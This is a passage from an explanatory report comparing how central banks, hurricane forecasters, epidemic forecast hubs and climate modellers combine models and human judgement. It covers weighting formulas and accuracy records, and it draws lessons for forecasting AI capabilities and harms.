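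At a "constraints meeting" about five weeks before publication, staff settle the figures for the current quarter and the next one. For inflation, they forecast the prices of different goods and services separately and combine them, taking account of surveys and wage data. The rest of the forecast has to start from these figures. Meanwhile, a separate team forecasts the world economy.

Staff then work out the medium-term forecast with the help of COMPASS, which the Bank adopted as its central model in 2011. COMPASS is a *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* model. Its equations describe households and firms that plan ahead in an economy with random shocks and slowly adjusting prices and wages. Its designers kept it small so staff could update it quickly. *The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) explains that COMPASS forecasts only fifteen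 variables, and that a suite of more than 50 other models makes up for what it leaves out. Some contain mechanisms COMPASS lacks, such as an energy sector or banks. Others extend the forecast to more variables, and a third group produces rival forecasts of the variables COMPASS already covers.

COMPASS has no banks, for example, so a banking crisis would not affect its forecasts directly. To correct for a gap like this, staff identify the missing economic mechanism, estimate its effect with one or more models from the suite, and then adjust COMPASS so that its forecast reproduces that effect. The suite's result therefore enters the forecast as a correction to the central model, and staff don't need to average the two.

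By the time of Bernanke's visit, COMPASS had lost much of its importance. Staff no longer used it to estimate how interest rates affect the economy, because it left out some of the ways they do. They now used it mainly to combine the other models' results and people's judgements in one consistent set of accounts.

In the second or third week, staff present a provisional forecast to the committee, whose members question it and add their own judgements over a series of meetings. In recent years, for instance, members had come to believe that high inflation was raising wages by more, and for longer, than the models showed, so they changed the forecasts for inflation and wages. Each round's changes usually add to those of earlier rounds. In the last week, the members approve the forecast, vote on the interest rate on Wednesday, and publish the forecast and the rate decision on Thursday.

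The Bank describes the published forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase with no formal definition. Members discuss and negotiate the forecast until they are comfortable with it, and no formula sets the weight of any model or person. Members vote individually on the interest rate but cannot formally dissent from the forecast.

The standard assumptions can mislead people who take the forecast as the committee's view of what will happen. In February 2021, the committee assumed that the government's scheme to pay furloughed workers would end as announced, although observers widely expected a renewal. The government renewed the scheme shortly afterwards, and unemployment was lower than forecast. The AI Futures Project's assumption of no deliberate slowdown could mislead readers in the same way.

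### A suite that runs without judgement

The Bank also has a suite of purely statistical models, which it built in 2005 to provide forecasts free of judgement. *Forecast combination and the Bank of England's suite of statistical forecasting models* (Kapetanios, Labhard and Price, 2007) describes thirteen models that forecast both growth and inflation, and two that forecast only inflation.

The simplest model in the suite is a random walk, which predicts that the latest value will continue. The suite also has an ordinary autoregression and eight vector autoregressions, which predict several variables from one another's past. Some include the money supply, some use variables selected for forecasting performance, and some are built to recover quickly after a lasting change in the economy. Two other models allow growth or inflation to behave differently in different conditions. One is a Markov-switching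 model with two regimes, and the other is a smooth-transition model whose behaviour depends on a threshold. A factor model condenses a large set of data into a common trend. The two extra inflation models let the relationships between variables drift over time.

The Bank combined these forecasts in two main ways. One was equal weighting. The other, which Kapetanios and colleagues preferred, used the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), a measure of how well a model fits past data with a penalty for complexity. If model i has pᵢ parameters and Lᵢ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, then

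AICᵢ = 2pᵢ − 2 ln Lᵢ

A lower AIC is better. If Δᵢ is the gap between a model's AIC and the lowest in the suite, the model's weight is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

Suppose two models fit the data equally well, but the second has one more parameter. Its AIC is 2 higher, so it gets 27 percent of the weight and the simpler model gets 73 percent. If it had five extra parameters instead of one, it would get less than 1 percent.

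AIC weights rank models by their estimated distance from the truth and, unlike Bayesian model averaging, do not assume that one of the models is true. They come from each model's fit to past data, so they don't require a long record of its forecasts. But every model must give a likelihood for the same data. Most AI threat models do not, so this method could at best weight some of the capability forecasts.

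Kapetanios and colleagues tested the combinations on the 32 quarters from 1997 to early 2005, forecasting one to twelve quarters ahead. They divided each method's typical error (root mean squared error) by that of the autoregression, so a value below 1 means the method beat this simple benchmark.

| Quarters ahead | Growth: equal weights | Growth: AIC weights | Growth: smooth-transition model | Inflation: equal weights | Inflation: AIC weights | Inflation: smooth-transition model |
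|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.08 |

The AIC-weighted combination beat the benchmark autoregression at all twelve forecast horizons for both variables, by up to 7 percent for growth and 11 percent for inflation. Equal weighting did worse than the benchmark at six horizons for growth and seven for inflation. Equal weighting usually does well because it has no weights to estimate, but it probably did poorly here because the suite included some very inaccurate models. Ten quarters ahead, one of the vector autoregressions had 2.6 times the benchmark's error for growth and nearly 2.9 times for inflation, yet it received the same weight as the best model.

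For growth, the smooth-transition model alone beat the AIC-weighted combination at every forecast horizon, and the Markov-switching model beat it at every horizon but the first, where they tied. For inflation, the smooth-transition model lost to the benchmark from ten quarters onwards, while the combination still beat it. Forecasters in 1997 could not have been sure which model would do best, and a forecaster in that position may reasonably prefer the combination for its consistency. The evidence is thin, though, because only 21 of the forecasts made twelve quarters ahead had outcomes to compare with, and differences of a few percent over such a short period could easily be luck.

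### Averaging in Norway, separate forecasts at the Fed and the ECB

Norges Bank, the Norwegian central bank, went further towards formal averaging. In 2006 it began a project to improve its short-term forecasts, which Bjørnland, Jore and colleagues (2008) describe in *Improving and evaluating short term forecasts at the Norges Bank*. They weighted each model by how well it had forecast growth and inflation since 1999, and the combined forecasts were more accurate than those of the individual models. The project led to the *system for averaging models*, which pools whole probability distributions from three main types of model. Aastveit, Gerdrup and Jore (2011) describe the system in *Short-term forecasting of GDP and Inflation in Real-Time*.

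The two standard ways to pool probabilities are the *linear pool*, which is a weighted average, and the *logarithmic pool*, which is a weighted geometric average rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the probability of inflation above 4 percent is 10 percent in one model and 50 percent in another. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 30 percent. For the logarithmic pool, the geometric average of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.224, and the geometric average of the probabilities that inflation is 4 percent or lower, 0.9 and 0.5, is 0.671. Dividing 0.224 by the sum of the two averages gives 25 percent. If either model gave inflation above 4 percent a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool would also be zero, however high the other model's probability was.

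Bjørnland, Gerdrup and colleagues (2010) compared these methods on Norwegian growth and inflation. Logarithmic pools did better than linear ones. It generally worked best to weight models by their scores, which are higher when a model gave a high probability to what then happened. Choosing a single model generally produced poor probability forecasts. The study covered one country's economy and quantities that statisticians measure every quarter, so the result on logarithmic pools may not carry over to rare events, where it matters more that one model can rule out an outcome for the whole pool.

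Even in Norway, averaging supplies only the short-term part of the forecast. The bank's main model is a structural model of the same type as COMPASS, and policymakers contribute to the forecast and formally approve it.

At the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB), staff produce the forecast with little or no input from policymakers. Bernanke thinks this is probably because both have large policy committees whose members are spread over a wide area, which would make it hard to build a forecast together. The ECB publishes the staff forecast, which its policymakers don't formally approve, and they add their own assessment of the risks. The Fed releases its staff forecast only after five years, with the transcripts of its policy meetings. Each quarter, it publishes anonymous projections from each participant in its policy committee instead.

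The Fed's method shows the public how far policymakers disagree, which the Bank of England's negotiated forecast hides. But the projections are not the committee's official view, and Bernanke says the public sometimes misunderstands this. They are also less independent than they look, because the staff forecast, which participants receive before the meeting, strongly influences most of them.

### Does judgement make the forecasts more accurate?

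Fawcett, Körber and colleagues (2015) provide the most direct evidence in *Evaluating UK point and density forecasts from an estimated DSGE model*. They compared the committee's published forecasts with those of COMPASS and the statistical suite from 2000 to early 2013, a period that includes the financial crisis. They re-estimated the models for every quarter using the data available at the time.

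For forecasts less than a year ahead, the committee was the most accurate on both growth and inflation. Further ahead, COMPASS was best for inflation and the statistical suite was best for growth, while the committee's inflation forecasts had the largest errors. Few of these differences were statistically significant, but at a year ahead the basic version of COMPASS did significantly worse than the committee, the suite and a version of COMPASS with extra survey data.

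Much of the committee's short-range advantage seems to have come from more recent data. Its members could use data from a few days before publication, while the models' data were usually about a month older. *How did the Bank's forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that COMPASS's inflation forecasts up to a year ahead became competitive with the committee's when the researchers gave it the staff's inflation forecast for the next two quarters. When Fawcett and colleagues gave it a survey of outside forecasters' growth expectations, its growth forecasts after the crisis were competitive with the committee's at every forecast horizon.

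So people helped, but partly by supplying facts that a model could also use. The inflation experiment doesn't cleanly separate information from judgement, because the staff's short-term forecast also contains judgement.

COMPASS dates from 2011, so its designers already knew about most of the events it "forecast" in the test. The committee had no such hindsight, which is a reason to discount COMPASS's better record at forecasting inflation further ahead.

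The financial crisis shows how both models and judgement can fail. The committee expected growth to recover quickly, but world growth was weaker, credit was tighter, and import and energy costs were higher than it had assumed. The basic version of COMPASS did worse because its long-run growth rate came from pre-crisis data, so it kept predicting a return to earlier growth rates that did not happen. The statistical suite used only the latest seven years of data, so its growth forecasts fell as the slump began to dominate those years.

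Fawcett and colleagues also tested whether outcomes occurred as often as the forecast probabilities implied. Forecasts from the committee, the suite and all three versions of COMPASS failed this test both one and two years ahead. One quarter ahead, the committee's range for inflation was too wide and the models' ranges were too narrow.

A planner who worries mainly about disasters might also rank the methods differently. The statistical suite had the most accurate single-number forecasts of growth at longer horizons. But its probability forecasts at those horizons scored substantially worse than the other methods' because it had given so little probability to a slump like the one in the crisis. An incident unit prepares for the worst outcomes, so it should care more about how well the probability forecasts scored.

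Fawcett and colleagues review studies from other countries, with mixed results. In the US, a structural model forecast growth and inflation more accurately than the Fed's staff did at horizons of three quarters or more. In Sweden, the central bank's policymakers tended to forecast more accurately than both a structural model and a statistical one. Across these studies, judgement helps most consistently in the near term, when people have information that the models lack. For forecasts a year or more ahead, which matter most for setting interest rates, judgement beats the models at most half the time.

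### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Inflation began to rise around the world in 2021 and peaked in the middle of 2022. Bernanke compared how well six central banks had forecast inflation one year ahead. The table shows their typical errors in percentage points. It leaves out the Federal Reserve, which publishes its forecasts on a different timetable.

| Central bank | 2015 to 2019 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
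|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |

When inflation rose, the Bank of England's typical error grew sevenfold. The Riksbank went from the smallest error of the six to the largest, and Norges Bank from the largest to the second smallest. The banks forecast different economies, which suffered different shocks, so comparing their errors is not a fair test of their methods. Still, anyone who had chosen a method to copy by its record in the calm years would have chosen the Riksbank's, which then had the largest errors.

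Outside forecasters missed the surge as badly as the Bank did, even when their forecasts were pooled. Consensus Economics, a London firm, averages the forecasts of a large panel, and individual forecasters have rarely beaten that average consistently. The average's typical error for UK inflation was 4.67 points, against the Bank's 4.60, and the two sets of errors from 2015 to 2023 had a correlation of 0.97. By the formula for correlated errors, averaging two equally accurate forecasts with that correlation reduces the expected squared error by only 1.5 percent.

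The Bank and the outside panel erred in the same direction when inflation rose, but their errors were not always so similar. In 2020, the Bank overestimated how fast the UK economy would grow a year later and the panel underestimated it, at one point by about ten percentage points each. They had disagreed about when the economy would reopen and what would happen then. Their errors cancelled, so an average of these two forecasts would have been close to the actual growth rate.

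One reason was the rise in energy prices. Oil prices rose by about 150 percent between the start of 2021 and June 2022, and UK gas prices by 520 percent between the start of 2021 and August 2022. The Bank's forecasts assumed that energy prices would follow futures prices, and financial markets had not predicted the rise either. The pandemic had also disrupted global supply chains. A suite of models does not help with such events if every model assumes the same energy prices.

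The Bank's central model, COMPASS, also had faults. In the model, people always expect inflation to be 2 percent in the long run, so its forecasts tend to return to the target, and Bernanke found that they did so too quickly. It also lacked a detailed energy sector. Staff estimated it using data from 1993 onwards, just after the UK had adopted an inflation target, so the data included little high inflation.

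Bernanke concludes that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable", and takes the similar errors of so many forecasters as evidence that global shocks caused most of them. That is plausible, but similar errors would also occur if the forecasters shared faulty ideas about inflation. He allows for this, and says any such faults were common to central banks in general. One way to tell the explanations apart is to rerun the old forecasts with actual energy prices and see how much of the error remains. He recommends that the Bank make such calculations regularly.

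These figures measure forecast error, not the planning error in the banks' interest-rate decisions. In hindsight, all seven central banks that Bernanke compared were late to raise rates, starting in late 2021 or early 2022. The Bank of Canada had the smallest forecast errors of the six in the table, yet it raised rates later than the Bank of England, whose errors were 50% larger. This does not show that Canada chose worse, because the best date depended on each country's circumstances, and Bernanke warns against drawing such conclusions.

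### Bernanke's recommendations and the Bank's reply

Bernanke made twelve recommendations and called the Bank's tools its most serious problem. Some of its software was out of date, and staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. The quarterly forecast took up so much of their time that they neglected to maintain the models, which made each forecast slower to produce. He advised the Bank to spend more on this work and to replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it. He said the new system should not assume that long-run inflation expectations stay at 2 percent, and should allow for wages and prices pushing each other up.

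Maintaining a suite of 50 models is thus a lot of work even for an institution with a large professional staff. A small AI governance office that tried to copy the suite would probably end up with models nobody had time to update, and might do better with three or four.

Bernanke also criticised how the Bank used judgement. Because each forecast starts from the last one, staff and committee tend to make small changes even when the economy has changed fundamentally. Repeated corrections to a model's results can also hide that the model is wrong. If members have to raise the wage forecast every quarter, for instance, the equation for wages probably needs replacing. He recommended that staff regularly investigate large errors and discuss with the committee whether the models, the standard assumptions or people's judgements caused them.

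His main proposal for decisions was to add *scenarios* to the central forecast. A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, usually given without a probability. The committee and staff would choose them early in each round. Some would compare paths for interest rates. Others would explore a risk, such as a jump in energy prices, or test how a policy would turn out if one of the committee's beliefs about the economy were wrong.

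Scenarios could change a decision even if the central forecast stayed the same. If the committee most fears persistent inflation, it can set interest rates somewhat higher than the central forecast alone would justify, as insurance. A scenario shows how much damage the policy would do if inflation persisted, and therefore what the insurance is worth. It does not show how likely persistent inflation is, so members must still weigh the scenarios themselves, and two members could draw opposite conclusions from the same set.

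Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish some of these scenarios and to drop its *fan charts*, the shaded bands that show a range of possible outcomes around each forecast. The Bank bases the width of the bands mainly on its past forecast errors. Bernanke found that the charts had weak foundations and got little attention from the public. But they attach probabilities to outcomes, which scenarios usually do not, so readers would learn less about how likely an outcome is, although the scenarios would tell them more about what could go wrong.

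The review arguably did not go far enough. It recommended giving the central forecast less prominence, but kept both the forecast and its assumption that interest rates follow the path markets expect, even when the committee disagrees with that path. Several other central banks publish their own interest rate forecasts instead. Bernanke discussed this change but left it for later because its consequences would be large. He also advised the Bank to move cautiously on policy and communication until its tools had improved. Improving the tools first makes sense, since staff who struggle to finish one forecast in time cannot produce four, but it delayed the changes most likely to affect decisions.

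In its reply, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations. It admitted that during the recent shocks it had struggled to balance the models' results and human judgement well in a single forecast. It said that giving that forecast less weight might work better when shocks are large or the economy's structure changes, and it named the emergence of AI as one possible cause of such a change.

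The Bank's reply was more cautious about scenarios. The Bank would have to decide how many to produce, which risks they should cover and which to publish, and the committee would have less time to discuss the central forecast. The Bank also saw a further advantage in scenarios, because they could express different views among members who now have to agree on one forecast. It had not decided whether scenarios could replace the fan charts. It planned to introduce the changes in stages and promised a public update by the end of 2024.

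Judging the effect of such changes takes years. If the Bank had adopted a new method at the start of 2025, it could score only about four one-year-ahead forecasts by the end of 2026, and it could not score the first three-year forecast until early 2028. A few unusual quarters could dominate such a short record, as the surge in inflation did. The effect on decisions is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe what interest rates the committee would have set under the old method.

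## What happens when weather, epidemic and climate models are pooled?

The US National Hurricane Center can measure the error in each forecast within five days, and in 2025 it issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Epidemic forecasters get new data every week, although the virus and people's behaviour may change from one wave to the next. Climate scientists wait decades to learn whether a projection was right. Forecasts of AI test scores a few months ahead are most like epidemic forecasts in this respect. Forecasts of AGI are closer to climate projections, but climate scientists can at least test their models against more than a century of past warming.

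### Hurricanes

The center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Its forecasters have three hours to prepare each forecast, and the large physics models finish too late to be used. The center therefore takes a model's previous run, usually six hours old, and shifts the predicted track to match the storm's actual position (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). All the models then start from the same place and time, so the center can combine their predicted positions.

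Forecasters call the result a *consensus*. The center's TVCA consensus is a plain average of the storm positions several models forecast. Its HCCA consensus gives more weight to models with better records and corrects for the models' usual biases. The table shows average errors for the 2025 Atlantic season in nautical miles. The European model was the best single model over the 2023 to 2025 seasons. The center first used AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in the 2025 season.

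| Hours ahead | TVCA (plain average) | HCCA (weighted) | European model | Google DeepMind | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 36.2 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| 72 | 98.8 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| 96 | 139.6 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 111.7 | 113.9 |
| 120 | 189.7 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 173.1 | 168.5 |

All of them are far more accurate than a baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. The baseline's three-day forecasts missed by 294 nautical miles.

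The DeepMind model beat the consensus forecasts at three days, with an error 24 percent smaller than HCCA's and a third smaller than TVCA's. HCCA was 6 percent better at five days, but that comparison rests on 59 forecasts of a few storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share errors. In the eastern Pacific, the DeepMind model beat every consensus from two to five days ahead, with a five-day error of 87 nautical miles against HCCA's 121.

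This is weaker evidence against pooling than it looks. In a comparison of the 2023 to 2025 seasons that did not include DeepMind, the consensus forecasts of Atlantic tracks were better than any single model's. DeepMind's forecast is itself an average of many runs of one model. A pool that includes DeepMind might also beat DeepMind alone. By the formula for correlated errors, an equally weighted average of the DeepMind and HCCA three-day forecasts would be more accurate than DeepMind's if neither is biased and their errors have a correlation below about 0.48.

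The ranking can also change from one season to the next. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind predicted wind speeds better than HCCA from 36 to 96 hours ahead. But Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) shows that HCCA had the smallest wind-speed errors of the 2026 season up to 6 September, while DeepMind was about as accurate as the official forecast.

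At four and five days, the plain average did worse than the European model alone, probably because some of the other models were very poor at that range. The main American model, the GFS, had an error of 362 nautical miles at five days, about twice the European model's. HCCA can give such a model less weight because its weights are fitted to a long record of comparable forecasts, which the economists in the forecast combination puzzle lacked.

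Planners also need a forecast that doesn't change too much from one update to the next. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts, which people prepare using the models, were about as accurate as TVCA at four and five days but changed less between runs. Evacuations take days to organise, so they are hard to plan when a coast is forecast to be in danger in the morning and safe by the afternoon. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the models disagreed widely about its path, but NOAA, the agency that runs the center, says the official forecast four days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off.

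### Epidemics: a median of many teams

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Each week, universities, companies and individuals sent it forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next four weeks. The hub had collected forecasts from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

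Each team described its forecast with *quantiles*. Its 97.5 percent quantile was the number of deaths it thought there was a 97.5 percent chance of not exceeding. For most of the pandemic, the Hub's ensemble took the median of the teams' numbers at each quantile. If three teams put their 97.5 percent quantile at 900, 1,100 and 4,000 deaths, the ensemble's would be 1,100. Using the median keeps one extreme forecast from distorting the ensemble, but it also limits the influence of a single team that correctly expects a surge.

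The Hub scored forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For a 95 percent range from l to u, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/0.05) × (distance from the outcome to the range, or zero if the outcome falls inside)

A forecast range of 900 to 1,100 deaths scores 200, its width, if the outcome falls inside it. If 1,150 people die, the outcome is 50 above the range and the score is 200 + 40 × 50, or 2,200. The full score combines penalties for several ranges with the error of the median forecast, and lower is better. Researchers then compare each model with a baseline that projects last week's number to continue and has a relative score of 1.

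*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the ensemble and the baseline, on US deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble had the best score, 0.61 (lower is better), just ahead of two single models with 0.63 and 0.64. Nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the outcome 90 percent of the time, while some teams' ranges contained it less than half the time.

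The ensemble had the best overall score because its forecasts were rarely bad. It ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of them, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Its score was only about 3 percent better than that of the best single model, so most of the benefit came from not having to guess in advance which model would be best. Different models led in different phases of the pandemic.

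### Where the epidemic models failed together

The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Cramer and colleagues found this pattern in both the individual models and the ensemble in all four waves they examined closely. In some of these waves, including North Dakota's in late 2020, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80 percent of the time.

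Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so case counts help forecasters predict deaths, but forecasters of cases have no such early signal. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that 95 percent ranges contained the outcome less than half the time as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In the last ensemble forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95 percent range in most places, even one week ahead, and the CDC then stopped posting case forecasts.

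Some models did predict turning points. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes two that anticipated the fall in Polish cases in 2021, and calls this a rare exception. Both simulated the epidemic in detail, and their teams drew on experience of how earlier restrictions in Poland had worked. Most models extrapolated the recent trend, which is accurate until the trend ends and then makes them all wrong at once. A median across many such models will therefore follow the trend, even if two models in the pool predict a turn for good reasons.

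A harsher evaluation, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, reports that about two thirds of the models failed to beat a forecast of no change in cases, and that ensembles were not superior when compared wave by wave. Lopez and colleagues largely agree on the first point, since only seven of the 22 teams they compared at state level beat the baseline. But the Hub's ensemble was one of the seven. The studies probably disagree about ensembles partly because the harsher one scored percentage errors in single-number forecasts, which doesn't measure how well an ensemble's ranges reflect its uncertainty.

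### Flu and the search for better weights

The CDC has run FluSight, a similar programme for influenza, since the 2013–14 season. Its ensemble is also an unweighted median, and its main target since 2021 has been weekly hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored the ensemble against its members and the baseline.

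| Model | 2021–22 relative score (rank of 23) | 2022–23 relative score (rank of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 (1st) | 0.67 (2nd) |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 (2nd) | 0.77 (5th) |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 (3rd) | 0.70 (3rd) |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 1.02 (8th) | 0.61 (1st) |

The winner of the second season had been slightly worse than the baseline in the first, so few people would have chosen it. But the first season's winner, CMU-TimeSeries, beat the ensemble again in the second. Two seasons are too few to tell whether a planner could have relied on it to do so. The ensemble also performed poorly when admissions changed quickly. In one week of the second season, its 95 percent ranges for admissions four weeks ahead contained the actual number in only 15 percent of places.

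CDC researchers have tested whether weighting models by recent performance would help. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) gave each model a weight proportional to exp(−θ × its relative score), capped at 30 percent. A higher θ makes the weights respond more strongly to performance. If θ is 2, a model with a score of 0.7 gets 1.8 times the weight of a model with a score of 1. Each week, the researchers chose θ to suit the previous two, four or six weeks, and combined the forecasts by weighted mean or weighted median.

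In each of three seasons, at least one of these six versions beat the unweighted median, but the best version varied between seasons and between national and state forecasts. The weighted mean based on two weeks of results was best for national admissions in 2024–25, when it cut the error score by 20 percent, but it had more than doubled the score in 2022–23. The weighted median based on six weeks of results beat the unweighted median in the first two seasons but did 8 percent worse in the third, when admissions had several peaks. The weighted median based on two weeks of results beat the unweighted median for state forecasts in all three seasons, but did 10 percent worse for national admissions in 2022–23. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may remain the best choice until one method proves consistently better.

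### Forecasts that depend on policy

Beyond about four weeks, an epidemic depends on decisions and events that nobody can forecast well, such as vaccine approvals and new variants. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same assumptions. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertainty with two of another. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Each round had between four and nine teams, and the projections covered three to twelve months.

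In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked whether reality fell between the high and low levels of each assumption. They could check 19 assumptions in 14 published rounds, and reality fell between the levels for 14 of the 19. This held for all eight assumptions about the virus and immunity, but for only six of the eleven about how many people would get vaccinated. The researchers had no data to check the assumptions about masks, distancing and similar measures, so the policy assumptions most open to political choice remain untested.

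Even assumptions that were good at first became outdated. A variant that the scenarios had not foreseen took over in seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. Turning a scenario into a published projection took five weeks on average, which used up part of that time, and the Hub cancelled one round when Omicron appeared. Later rounds included a hypothetical new variant in their assumptions and stayed usable throughout. AI planners could likewise reserve one scenario for a capability that nobody has specified yet.

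Pooling worked well while the assumptions held. The ensemble ranked first in 19 of 42 comparisons and in the top three in 39. It also partly corrected the teams' overconfidence. Its 95 percent ranges for cases contained the outcome 79 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the median team.

The pooling method was part of the reason. Suppose one team expects between 100 and 200 deaths and another between 300 and 400, each treating every number in its range as equally likely. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 200 to 300, which both teams had ruled out. A linear pool puts half the probability on each original range and none between them. The Hub used a linear pool that dropped the highest and lowest values, because its organisers regarded the teams' models as different hypotheses about the epidemic. This pool did better than the median of quantiles.

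However, the pooled models still predicted turning points poorly. The ensemble correctly projected growth in only 24 percent of the periods when the epidemic was growing, and its projections of the Delta wave's timing and size were wrong even though the scenarios had Delta's transmissibility about right. In 18 of the 42 comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not give the most accurate projections, so the ensemble's accuracy sometimes came from less realistic assumptions.

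These are all measures of forecast error. The projections informed the 2022 US decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. Comparing projections of the same epidemic with and without boosters can be useful even if both miss the actual number of cases. But Howerton and colleagues did not test whether the projections led to better decisions, and left that to future research.

### Climate models that ran too hot

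The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project gives research institutes around the world the same emissions scenarios and collects the results of their climate models. For years, most users weighted every model equally. This was reasonable when nobody had a good basis for unequal weights, and the average of the models usually matched the observed climate better than any single model did.

The latest generation of climate models made weighting all models equally harder to defend. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) examined 27 of them in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* and found climate sensitivities, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, with ten above 4.5 °C. The high values came mainly from how the models simulated low clouds outside the tropics. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body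 that assesses climate science, used evidence from past warming, ancient climates and the physics of individual processes to put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* that continuing to average all the models would overstate future warming.

Institutes also borrow one another's code. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) showed in *Climate model genealogy* that models with common ancestry produce similar results. The British model UKESM1, for example, extends another British model, HadGEM3, and both have a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. Averaging them as independent models counts much the same treatment of clouds twice. If two unrelated models each gave 3 °C and two closely related models each gave 5.4 °C, the average would be 4.2 °C with all four weighted equally and 3.8 °C with the related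 pair counted as one model.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) proposed a formula that deals with both problems in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. Model i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

where the sum runs over the other models. Dᵢ measures how far the model's results are from observations, and Sᵢⱼ how far they are from those of model j. A poor match with observations shrinks the top of the fraction. An exact copy elsewhere in the ensemble adds 1 to the bottom, so each of the two copies gets half a vote if no other model resembles them. Researchers still have to choose the two σ values, which decide how quickly a model loses weight and how similar two models must be to count as relatives.

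Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to 33 models in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*. In a very high emissions scenario, the weighting reduced the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7 °C above the 1995–2014 level.

The IPCC's 2021 report used different methods for different quantities rather than a single set of weights. For global temperature, it combined the models' projections with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity. For many regional changes, it reported the models' projections at a given level of global warming, such as 2 °C, regardless of when each model reaches it. A model that warms too fast can still give useful projections of rainfall at 2 °C, and this method uses them without relying on the model's timing.

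Climate scientists can also separate bad assumptions from bad models, much as Howerton and colleagues did for COVID-19. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

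### Which conditions AI forecasts meet

Averaging models is most useful when they estimate the same quantity and their errors partly cancel. Learning how much weight to give each model also requires many observed outcomes from a process that doesn't change too quickly.

| Forecasts | Same question? | Do errors cancel? | Outcomes for learning weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane tracks | Yes | Largely | Hundreds each season |
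| Epidemics, weeks ahead | Yes | Poorly at turning points | Weekly, but the best model keeps changing |
| Epidemics under scenarios | Yes, by design | Partly | Only while the assumptions hold |
| Climate | Yes, by design | Partly, because models share code | Past climate, but no future outcomes for decades |
| AI test scores, months ahead | If forecasters agree on the test | Doubtful if they extrapolate the same record | Some, from a fast-changing process |
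| AGI and severe AI harm | Rarely | Nobody can measure it yet | None |

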